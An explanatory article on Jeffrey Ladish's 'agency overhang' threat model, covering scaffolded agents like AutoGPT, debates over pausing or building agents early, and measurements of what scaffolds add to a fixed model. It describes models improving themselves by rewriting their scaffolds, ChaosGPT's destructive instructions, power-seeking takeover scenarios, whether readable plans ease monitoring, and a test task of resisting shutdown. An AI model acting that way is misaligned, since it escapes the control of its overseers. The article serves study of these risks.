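# Jeffrey Ladish's "The Agency Overhang": scaffolded language model agents and sudden capability gains

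## The post, the agent programs of spring 2023 and the threat model

An AI system has an agency overhang when it does short tasks very well but plans and carries out long ones badly, and its ability at long tasks could quickly catch up. The term comes from Jeffrey Ladish's *The Agency Overhang*, posted in April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. Ladish founded and directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do in cyberattacks and whether people can keep the most advanced models under control. Before that, he helped build the information security program at the AI company Anthropic through his consulting firm, Gordian.

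OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Within about two weeks, hobbyists had wrapped it in small programs that let it work through a list of tasks without a person typing each request. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were the best known. They worked badly, but Ladish worried about what would happen if such systems quickly began to work well when the models inside them were already as strong as GPT-4.

### Models and scaffolds

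A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one token (about three quarters of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. This gives them a base model, which continues whatever it receives in the same vein: after a question, it may well produce more questions. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into something more useful. Developers give it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and strengthens the tendencies behind the high scores. The aim is a model that follows instructions, reasons, or acts as an agent. The GPT-4 that the public used had already had post-training for following instructions. Ladish knew of nobody who had yet trained a model to work better inside a program like AutoGPT. (He uses "base model" more loosely, for whichever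 model such a program calls.)

A language model on its own answers a prompt and stops. It keeps no information from one call to the next unless the next prompt includes it, and it cannot open a web page or save a file. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and a task list. An agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions toward a goal. Nearly all the judgment in an agent comes from the model; the scaffold passes text back and forth and runs commands.

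### One cycle of AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. In his mid-April overview, *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the program uses GPT-4 to generate, rank and execute tasks, and an external memory to keep track of what it is doing.

Suppose the goal is to find three good pairs of headphones under $100 and save a comparison to a file. The scaffold sends the model this goal and prompts it for the tasks needed to achieve it. The model returns four: search for reviews, choose candidates, check prices, and write the comparison. The scaffold then prompts the model to rank the tasks, and the model puts the search first. Next, the model returns a command for a web search with a specific query, and the scaffold runs the search and stores the results in memory. The scaffold then sends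 the model the goal, the task and the results, and prompts it to assess whether the task is complete. The model may return a new task, such as searching for newer reviews because two of those found are five years old. The scaffold adds this task to the queue, the model ranks the queue again, and the cycle repeats. A scaffold can make these requests in separate prompts or combine several in one.

By default, *Auto-GPT* paused after each action until the user typed an approval. A "continuous mode" removed the pause. The developers advised against this mode in their instructions, because the program might run forever or do things the user would never have authorised.

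Yohei Nakajima's *babyagi* (2023) implements the idea in 140 lines, 105 of them actual code. It is a cut-down version of an agent he had shared on March 28. Nakajima ran a venture capital firm and was new to open-source software. The script runs an endless loop. It sends the first task on the list to the model, along with the objective and relevant earlier results, and stores the answer in a database. It then prompts the model to suggest new tasks based on that answer, and prompts it again to reorder the whole list. Nakajima called these three functions "agents" in the code, though each is only a different prompt to a model. In this version, executing a task meant getting text back, with no web browsing. The default model was GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, and the user could switch to another by changing a setting.

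That last detail matters for Ladish's argument because it means that anyone who builds a scaffold for today's model has also built one for the next. The speed of the work also impressed people. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), Seth Herd estimated that the first implementation took about three days, with GPT-4 writing all of BabyAGI's code. He called the existing versions limited and error-prone, but thought the ease of building them suggested that improvements might also come easily.

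### What AutoGPT had achieved by mid-April

AutoGPT quickly became the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Mowshowitz first said that it had accomplished nothing at all, then softened this a little. Some users said it was good at market research, and faster than questioning GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing by hand. Someone also claimed, without evidence, that it could hold complex conversations with customers. Otherwise the agent got distracted or confused, got stuck in loops and left work unfinished. Its successes were mostly things that GPT-4 could already do, though AutoGPT needed somewhat less prodding from the user.

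Part of Mowshowitz's evidence was that few people had shown off impressive results, as they usually do when a new tool produces them. This is weak evidence about a program only weeks old, and he treated it as weak. Most users were still setting the program up, and nobody had tried the obvious fixes for looping and distraction. He expected it to improve a good deal within weeks, even without a better model.

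Some developers blamed AutoGPT's looping on its memory, saying the program lost track of what it had already done and set itself the same subtask again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the limited context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at one call. AutoGPT also relied on its own feedback, so when the model misjudged its work, it carried the mistake into the next cycle as fact.

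This hurts long plans most. Suppose that each step succeeds independently with probability p, and that one failure ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, a 20-step plan works only about 36% of the time, and the longest plan with at least an even chance has 13 steps. That limit rises to 68 steps at p = 0.99 and 692 at p = 0.999. Ladish did not use this model, and it is crude because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. But it helps explain his worry, since a modest gain in reliability per step would make workable plans many times longer. Mowshowitz made a related point about AutoGPT, which splits a task until the pieces are small enough to do directly. Once a model can reliably do larger pieces, the scaffold can combine them into even larger tasks.

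### What Ladish meant by agency

Ladish defines agency as "the ability to generate and carry out complex plans to do specific things". His examples are running a software company and running a research program on cancer treatments. A system is more agentic when its plans can be more complex and take more steps. The definition does not require that the system be conscious or have goals of its own.

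By this standard, AutoGPT's stated aims far exceeded its abilities. An early description, which a LessWrong user quoted in *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, presented the program as developing and managing businesses to increase net worth, which is close to Ladish's first example. A later version, on the page for *Auto-GPT* by Significant Gravitas, Richards's company, left out the businesses and described the program as achieving whatever goal the user set.

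In 2023 there was no standard way to measure agency in this sense. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later introduced something close to one, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. Longer tasks don't always require more planning. Copying out a long table takes a person hours and needs almost no plan, while a short negotiation may need a subtle one. But in software and research, most tasks that take an expert a week have many dependent steps, so an agent that finishes one has shown much of what Ladish meant by agency.

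### The threat model

Ladish did not number his claims, but his argument separates into five.

1. Language models are already superhuman at many short tasks, and they plan and execute poorly. Ladish held that GPT-4 surpassed people along several important dimensions, without naming the dimensions or citing tests. For the weakness, AutoGPT was evidence enough.

2. Any of several developments could close the gap, and the danger does not depend on which one does. Developers might simply keep scaling up models on similar internet text. They might find new training methods, architectures or kinds of data. Or someone might write a better scaffold. Ladish stressed this point before he turned to AutoGPT, so the argument does not stand or fall with scaffolds.

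3. The gap could close fast. It might happen very suddenly during training, which Ladish compared to a "sharp left turn". That is the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's name for a point where a system's capabilities suddenly generalize and its alignment, meaning its fit with what its developers intend, does not. Or the change might be smoother and take weeks or months.

4. A system with both abilities would be far more dangerous than one with only the first. It would be much better at acquiring money, social influence and computing power, at manipulating large groups of people, and at improving itself.

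5. People may underestimate how quickly models could gain the missing abilities. For Ladish this was a danger over and above the general risk of rapid progress.

Much of what the idea of an "overhang" adds to the ordinary worry about powerful AI depends on claim 3. If the gap closed gradually over many years, a system with both abilities could still be dangerous, but people would have had weaker agents to learn from along the way. Ladish is least definite about this claim. He says the speed is hard to estimate, and he writes of "some risk" of a fast transition in one paragraph and a "significant risk" in another, without giving a probability for either. A slow transition would therefore be evidence against his view but would not strictly refute it.

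Claim 1 also contains some tension. Ladish says that models plan poorly, but also that they seem to have a lot of latent planning ability, which a scaffold can draw out by using separate prompts to plan, to judge the last action, and to read and write memory. How much of the weakness is only apparent matters for claims 2 and 3, because a clever piece of code could release latent ability overnight, while missing ability has to be trained in, which takes longer and happens mostly inside a few companies. In April 2023 nobody knew how much was latent and how much was missing. Mowshowitz expected tinkering with AutoGPT to reveal this soon by showing which problems a better scaffold could fix and which were hard for the model itself.

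Some people doubted that the gap would close soon. Mowshowitz discusses an essay by Sarah Constantin, who accepted that a sufficiently powerful agent would threaten humanity's existence but did not expect one in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. She argued that a dangerous agent needs a causal model of the world and a goal that stays the same when the agent's way of describing the world changes. She thought that researchers were nowhere near building either, and that AutoGPT fell far short of a real agent. Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT lacked a robust goal and that this weakness might be fatal. But he thought that years of tinkering with scaffolds could produce a goal about as robust as a human's, and that a good enough model of the world would have to include causes. They disagreed about whether the missing part of agency is an engineering problem or a conceptual one, and neither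 had a test to settle it. Claim 2 rests on the assumption that the problem is at least solvable by known kinds of work.

### Two corollaries

If scaffolds can add a lot to a model's capabilities, testing the model without one cannot show that it is safe. Ladish's example was a future GPT-5 that might pose little risk on its own but show dangerous capabilities once somebody connected it to a powerful scaffold. This is a problem for developers, who have to decide whether to release a model before outsiders have written their best scaffolds. Unlike the five claims, this argument depends on scaffolds mattering.

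The other corollary is that a model might improve itself by improving its scaffold. Because a scaffold is just code, a model that writes code well might write itself a better one, become more capable with it, and then write a better one again. This would need little computing power, unlike the kind of self-improvement people usually imagine, in which an AI system improves the way developers train it. In that case, Ladish thought, it would become very dangerous to let anyone on the internet experiment freely with a strong model. While he was hesitating over whether to mention the idea in public, a quick search showed him that AutoGPT users were already trying it. By his account, someone had also told AutoGPT to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible within a day of its release. The best-known attempt of this kind, ChaosGPT, had instructions to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear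 weapons and posted hostile tweets, but got no further.

Ladish was unsure how far anyone could get by combining GPT-4 with a scaffold, or whether this approach would ever lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He was concerned that it might do so without any further conceptual advance. He did not expect models to gain much yet from rewriting their own scaffolds, because they were still far worse than human programmers. He concluded that developers should stop training more powerful models for now and study weak agents with great care, whereas Mowshowitz thought it safer to turn the existing models into agents right away.

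### The first comments

The first readers to comment mostly accepted the danger but disagreed about whether the post was useful. One called its point "dead obvious" and thought that raising the alarm again only advertised a way to do harm, but later withdrew their endorsement of the remark. Another agreed that the idea was already public and worried more that such discussions would end up in the training data of future models. A third added that the post was an argument for being worried already, not for releasing agents into the world.

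The most specific prediction in the comments on *The Agency Overhang* came from a reader who had tested AutoGPT and looked at its code. This reader expected it to plan very well once it ran on a model with a context window a few times longer, such as the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 that was due soon. It would also need small refinements: a way to avoid loops, separate modules for long-term strategy and the current task, and perhaps a memory built from summaries. Herd, who had also expected quick progress, wrote after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected. He said that models had needed special training to reason well step by step, and that agents had been surprisingly bad at reading web pages until they could see them as images.

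## What counts as an overhang, and what to do about one

AI forecasters discussed overhangs well before Ladish's post. An overhang exists when one input to a capability is so far ahead of another that a small gain in the lagging input produces a large jump in what the system can do. The standard example is computing hardware. Suppose the world's chips could run a million copies of a human-level AI system, but nobody knew how to write the program. Once someone wrote it, all million copies could run. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines this situation and also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful systems are rare.

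The size of the surplus determines how far a capability can jump, but the speed of the jump depends on how quickly the lagging input can improve. LessWrong's wiki entry on *computing overhang* gives the example of a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The algorithmic gain was large, but over 15 years it comes to about one doubling a year, which is gradual. Similarly, GPT-4's strength at short tasks shows at most that there was a surplus. The danger Ladish described also requires planning to improve fast.

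"Overhang" has no settled meaning, which makes arguments about overhangs hard to follow. The LessWrong post *taboo compute overhang* reports that friends of the writer defined "hardware overhang" differently, and advises people to avoid such terms or define them at each use. The post prefers to say that there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

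### What is particular to the agency overhang

In Ladish's version, the surplus is skill at short tasks, while planning and execution lag behind. Closing this gap doesn't require spare chips. A hardware overhang could allow many copies of a new system to run, whereas an agency overhang could enable an existing system to carry out long plans.

An overhang is a condition that might lead to a sharp left turn, which is an event. In their analysis of the sharp left turn, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues describe how this could happen. A system gets steadily better at many skills, but one missing skill holds it back until something supplies it. A sharp left turn also includes a failure of alignment, whereas an agency gap could close suddenly in a system that stays aligned. Ladish would still worry about that system because people could misuse it.

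In 2024, Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a "planning overhang", in which a goal-seeking AI system can query a separate language model that plans and forecasts well. The language model need not be an agent itself. Larks had hoped that the first goal-seeking systems would be poor at planning and at understanding the world, so that people would deal with weak ones first, but a system with access to such a model would skip that stage.

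In a 2024 project proposal for AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, Anton Zheltoukhov used Ladish's term more narrowly, to mean the extra performance that better prompts and scaffolds could get out of an unchanged model. If this overhang is large, current safety tests understate what models can do. He planned to look for it by beating the best published results with highly specialised prompts and scaffolds. His definition makes the idea much easier to test, but it changes the subject somewhat. It covers a prompt that raises a model's score on short questions without making any plan longer, but not a training method that doubles the length of workable plans, which would be a central case for Ladish.

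### When is an ability latent?

A model may fail a task only because it lacks a tool. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a user who asks who the president is today. The model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, but the answer is "one search query away". Once a scaffold offers a search tool, the model can write the query, read the result and reply. A few lines of code are enough because the model already has the skills it needs. But Lambert treats tool use as a skill that models have to learn in training. A model that has never learned when to search may answer from memory even when it has a search tool.

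A model might have its tools but never have learned to recover from errors. When a calendar program rejects its meeting request because the date is in the wrong format, the model sends the same request again. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem. The usual agents could react to feedback over several steps, but they had no training in the software they were operating. Earlier methods completed less than half of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps. Chen and colleagues proposed training agents with reinforcement learning directly in that environment.

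One way to test whether the ability to recover is latent in the model with the calendar is to take the rejected request and the error message out of the long task and give them to the model as a short question. If it cannot say what went wrong, the ability is missing, and better prompting is unlikely to supply it. If it corrects the date at once, it has the knowledge but fails to apply it at the right moment. A scaffold that asks this question after every error might then fix the problem right away. A little training might also fix it, since the model would only have to learn when to do something it can already do. Calling the ability "latent" seems fair only if the model gets the short question right, though researchers still disagreed in 2025 about how much hidden ability models have.

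Ladish can count either failure as part of an overhang if it is fixed quickly. The difference still matters for policy because it determines who can close the gap. Anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold, but changing the model requires either access to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or a company willing to fine-tune it for customers.

### Holding agents back, or building them early

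Ladish proposed remedies for both routes. He wanted developers to stop training more powerful models, because each one adds to the overhang, and to put their resources into understanding the models they had. Researchers would start their work on agents with something like GPT-3, and move on to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only once they understood how its goals form and change under different training pressures. They would work under strong security and not publish results on what their agents could do. AI companies would prevent outsiders from fine-tuning models into agents, and would not do it themselves until they could run such experiments safely, which he thought most could not yet do.

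Ladish also anticipated the argument that it would be better to build agents now and use up the overhang, and he rejected it twice. He thought the danger came from the strength of the models, so adding agency would only bring it sooner. He partly conceded a weakness in his own plan. The goals of a weak agent are probably much easier to understand than those of a very capable one, so researchers might spend years studying GPT-3 and learn little about its successors.

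Mowshowitz, who did not address Ladish, argued for building agents early. His Plan A was to have AI systems that are not agents. He saw its appeal, since a vastly superhuman model that only answered questions might explain how to build safe fusion plants without pursuing any aim of its own. But the plan works only if nobody wraps such a model in a scaffold, and AutoGPT had shown that people would do so at the first opportunity. So he turned to Plan B, which was to make agents out of existing models so that people would meet gradually stronger agents and have chances to notice and correct problems.

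Ladish suggested getting a warning by giving an agent a goal, such as amassing gold in an online multiplayer game, and seeing whether it takes over the game world. Another possible warning sign was an agent that makes a profit by itself, without a low ceiling on its earnings. He asked people who wouldn't be worried by that to say in advance what would worry them.

Warnings are useful only if people act on them, though, and Mowshowitz himself expected they would not. He predicted that evaluators of a GPT-5-level model would find things that everyone involved had previously called reasons not to release it, and that the developer would announce some safeguards and release it anyway. If he is right, Plan B loses much of its benefit but still has the drawback of speeding up progress on agents.

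Larks also assumed that people would build agents anyway, and tentatively concluded that we should speed up research on agents and slow down work on language models that plan and forecast for people. Ladish would agree with slowing the models but not with speeding up the agents. The argument also implies that some safety research could help agents more than people. Suppose a technique for understanding models' inner workings makes their plans more reliable, raising them from slightly below human level to slightly above. People could already plan at human level, so they gain only the part of the improvement above that level. A future agent that plans badly by itself gains all of it. Larks thought such work clearly worthwhile only if it would also help people understand the agents.

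### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. In July 2023 he argued for publishing what Ladish wanted to keep private: test tasks, results, agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small design improvements where these were hard to separate from the results. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their systems will spend too little on security, and that governments respond mainly to capabilities they can see. He thought people in the field already know fairly well what models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

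Ladish attributed the overhang to spending. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they put only millions into agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, a small extra investment could produce a large improvement at any time. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer of them to make when companies began investing heavily in agents.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would give back about half a day later. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two of today's days to people working on the risks, because they can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Let r be the number of days that come back and w the value of each. The net effect, in today's days, is

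r × w − 1 = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

The gain and the loss cancel. But he was sympathetic to any value of r from 0 to 0.9, and he thought w might often be much higher than 2. The last column below uses w = 4 as an example.

| Days returned later (r) | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

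The net effect changes sign where r equals 1/w. At w = 2, speeding up agents does harm if less than half the time comes back and helps if more does. Nobody had measured r or w, but Christiano argued that r should be higher for neglected kinds of work. He pointed out that r must average zero across all of AI progress, since moving everything forward by a day brings the end a day closer. Areas with little investment can expand easily later, so work done there now replaces more of the work that would have followed.

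One commenter doubted this because practice with today's agents also teaches people how to build better ones, so they would make faster use of the next strong model. That would lower r. The post series *Slowing AI* similarly argues that policies that gain time now mostly don't reduce the time one can gain later, because a policy that slows dangerous AI makes similar policies more likely in future.

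Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents, though he tentatively guessed that the overall effect was positive. He strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for the sake of safety, since ordinary researchers would be looking for the same improvements anyway. He came close to Ladish on one point, writing that if existing models could already transform the world with the right scaffold, the most important thing by far would be to notice this and slow progress beyond GPT-4.

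### Are scaffolded agents easier to oversee?

Christiano was also tolerant of agents partly because of how they work. A scaffold such as AutoGPT splits a job into steps that a person can read, and at each step the model picks an action that a person would probably approve of. If a better scaffold lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one, more of the reasoning happens in plain text and less inside a network that nobody understands. He thought this made hidden aims less likely and oversight easier.

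The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the fullest case for this view in 2023. The agents they had in mind store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences, so a person, or a weaker AI system, can read a plan and stop it. They applied the idea to figures from Joseph Carlsmith, who had broken the risk of a catastrophe from AI into six propositions. They took only the last four, which leave open whether anyone builds AGI. Multiplying his probabilities for these gives a risk of about 10% that people lose control of AGI with catastrophic results, given that someone builds it:

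0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

The first factor is the chance that safe AGI is much harder to build than an unsafe system of similar ability. The second is the chance that some system then seeks power, and the third is the chance that it gets enough to disempower humanity permanently. The last is the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third factors tenfold and halved the second, which reduced the risk to about 0.05%. Milder cuts gave 1.9%. They offered these figures as illustrations, and the size of each cut is their judgement. They recommended this design only if people were going to build agents anyway, and did not recommend making AI systems more agentic.

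Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano that developers would not keep building agents this way. He said that AutoGPT did not work and that he knew of hardly any task where splitting up the work beat a good prompt. He expected developers to train models directly for long-term planning, using reinforcement learning on complicated, game-like environments. The planning would then happen inside the model, where nobody could read it, and he thought this was among the worst ways to build agents for alignment. When another commenter pointed to Voyager, a scaffolded agent that played Minecraft fairly well, Habryka accepted the example but suspected that outsiders wrote elaborate scaffolds mainly because they could not train the models, and that OpenAI would train its models instead.

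Christiano expected such training to make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked, and offered to bet on related predictions. Habryka was right at least about the direction of investment. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that was by then building environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser. A commenter had raised much the same objection with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who answered that a model trained to be agentic was not the kind of agent they meant. This answer protects their argument but makes it less relevant, because the safety benefit depends on developers choosing the readable design.

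### Whether a pause would hold

Habryka and Christiano disagreed about facts that time could settle. The value of r is also a factual question, though much harder to answer. Ladish differs from Mowshowitz and Larks mostly over whether anyone could make people stop. He introduced his research program as what would happen "in an ideal world". A pause that held everywhere would remove Plan B's premise that agents are inevitable. If no pause is possible, only careful people will follow Ladish's advice, and the least careful will build the first strong agents. Even people who later supported slowing down asked for much less than he did. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), Dean W. Ball, who had signed a letter on pacing AI development, says that he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than the current one.

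A temporary pause could itself create an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back up to it once the pause ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause sets them back two years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn how to do each training run from the one before, and because AI products bring in the money and talent needed for further progress.

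*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and infrastructure, so all three would grow more slowly while it lasted. The pause would leave safety researchers with less time to work on advanced models only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

One commenter calculated the effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Equal progress in algorithms would give another factor of 64, and doubling budgets each year would give a factor of 8, for a combined factor of about 32,000. That estimate is too high, because Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years. With one and a half generations, the same method gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, still a very large step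 to take at once.

The calculation also assumes that chipmakers and researchers carry on as before, which depends on what the pause covers. Another commenter estimated that a pause on only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Ladish's proposal covered large training runs and risky work on agents but not chip production, so it might have kept the agency overhang from growing while a compute overhang built up.

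## How much scaffolding adds to a model that is held fixed

Ladish thought a scaffold could draw out planning ability that language models already had. One way to test this is to keep the model the same, change the scaffold, and count how many more tasks the agent completes. METR did this with GPT-4, the model Ladish was writing about.

### METR's experiment on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published results from 195 tasks in 12 families. Some were practical jobs, such as repairing a server, building a small web service, or keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Others were difficult questions that the agent could research online. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, a limit METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

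METR built four scaffolds. The simplest let the model run system commands and Python code. The next used OpenAI's chat format and its standard way of calling tools. A third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked the best.

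METR also compared versions of GPT-4 with different amounts of post-training. In the simplest scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. In the most elaborate scaffold, the June version succeeded on 38%. The 30% and 38% figures each have a margin of error of about six points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, so better scaffolds may have added nothing. AutoGPT did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

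METR's experiment counts against a large overhang that scaffolds could release. Its four designs roughly traced a year of METR's own work on scaffolds, and they gained eight points at most. Some of that gain may have come from training the second copy of the model rather than from scaffold code. But the experiment is also evidence for a large overhang in post-training, which added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. Only OpenAI could do post-training on that scale. Part of this overhang was already gone when Ladish wrote, because the GPT-4 then on sale had been through some of the same training.

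METR gave reasons why the gains it measured could be too large or too small. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure is probably too low. It had also left out some families of tasks on which an earlier agent never succeeded, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. But it had not tried many obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that there was still substantial room for improvement. For Ladish's argument, the choice of tasks matters most. About three-fifths of the weight was on question answering and reasoning, so the experiment tested long plans only lightly.

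### Evidence of hidden ability

Three months earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues had reached a more worrying estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published results on prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several answers, and compared these techniques by calculating how much extra training would have had the same effect. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with a technique, and would have needed C′ to reach it without, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

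Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. The only agent scaffold with an estimate had a gain above 10, but it used about 80 times as much computing power per answer and was tested on short programming problems. These results show that cheap additions can improve a model as much as a lot of extra training would, but not that they help with long plans.

Ladish's own organisation, Palisade Research, reported a more striking improvement over earlier results, but the models differed as well as the scaffolding. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of the tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Google DeepMind had reported 29%, and a team that built special interactive tools had reported 72%. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, while Palisade used GPT-4o, with OpenAI's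 reasoning model o1-preview writing the plans, and allowed five attempts per task. The teams also left out different tasks.

Palisade's own results allow a fairer comparison. In a scaffold that followed the benchmark's original design, GPT-4o solved 50% of 85 tasks with ten attempts at each. In Palisade's scaffold, with GPT-4o also writing the plans, it solved 92% with five attempts. That is a very large gain for a fixed model, but the original design stopped the agent after ten actions, showed the model only the last five, and cut each output to 500 characters. This design seems to have suited GPT-4o particularly badly, since GPT-4o solved only 30% of the tasks on a single attempt, while the older GPT-4 solved 47%.

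Turtayev and colleagues also removed parts of their final agent one at a time. Without the planning step, it solved three fewer of the 85 tasks. The agent often solved a task in only one or two turns. So Palisade found a good deal of ability that other testers had missed, but most of it was skill at short tasks, which Ladish already thought was high. Agents also occasionally submitted answers that belonged to other tasks, so some of the tasks may have been in the training data.

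The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks how much scaffolds help over time. It uses SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects, and compares the strongest model in a minimal loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold written by outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold increased the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since shrunk. The institute does not know whether scaffolds are losing their value, whether the best agents have few tasks left to improve on, or whether developers need time to write good scaffolds for new models.

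### Commercial agents against a simple loop

By 2026 AI companies were selling scaffolds that they had tuned for their own models. The best known were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026 METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex gave models longer time horizons than ReAct and Triframe, the general-purpose scaffolds it normally uses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe prompts the model separately before each action to give advice, propose several actions and rate them.

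With the model Opus 4.5, the commercial scaffold Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. With GPT-5, the commercial scaffold Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. To make each sample, a computer draws at random from the original results, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates both scaffolds' time horizons. The percentages show how often the commercial scaffold came out ahead, not how large its lead was or what share of tasks it won. Two equally good scaffolds would each win about half the samples, so 50.7% is no sign of a difference. The 14.5% favours Triframe, which won the other 85.5%, but researchers usually want at least 95% before they call a difference real.

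The products were at some disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work, and METR's tasks had no user. Codex often finished by offering to do more, but nobody was there to accept. Claude Code's habit of working through a list could also hurt its results. In one run it made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR ruled out a shortage of tokens as an explanation for Claude Code's performance, since giving it four times as many hardly changed its time horizon.

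The results suggest that a simple scaffold like ReAct, a loop with a few good tools, already provides most of the benefit of scaffolding.

Larger comparisons from later in 2026 mostly agree, at least for repairing software. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is now a common word for a scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs also repeated the same combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same agent. On a larger set, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

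The scaffold had a much clearer effect on cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between three scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested freely downloadable models and also found that the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

Some gaps are much wider. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another. The lower figure came from a generalist scaffold, so the gap may reflect how much a poor fit can lose more than how much hidden ability a good scaffold can release. As an example of how easily this happens, Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection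 to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

The pattern changes on longer and more open-ended work. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at ten models and found that elaborate scaffolds helped less with software repairs as models got stronger. On one leaderboard, the OpenHands scaffold led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 with a stronger model. But when the task was to write a whole program or complete a project with existing code, stronger models could benefit more. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a similar result by Starace on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, where the scaffold made a difference of up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the prediction failed, and the most capable model gained the most at the harder level. If a better scaffold could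 still bring out more planning ability, it would probably do so in this kind of work, which is also closest to what Ladish meant by agency.

### A better scaffold or the next model

In 2025 Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argued on LessWrong that current models have many untapped capabilities and that safety tests ignore them. He said companies were rushing to build new models instead of exploring the ones they had. People know far more about what GPT-3 can do than they did at its release, and he expected the same to happen with today's models. A developer that promises to stop when its model shows a dangerous ability might therefore notice the ability much too late.

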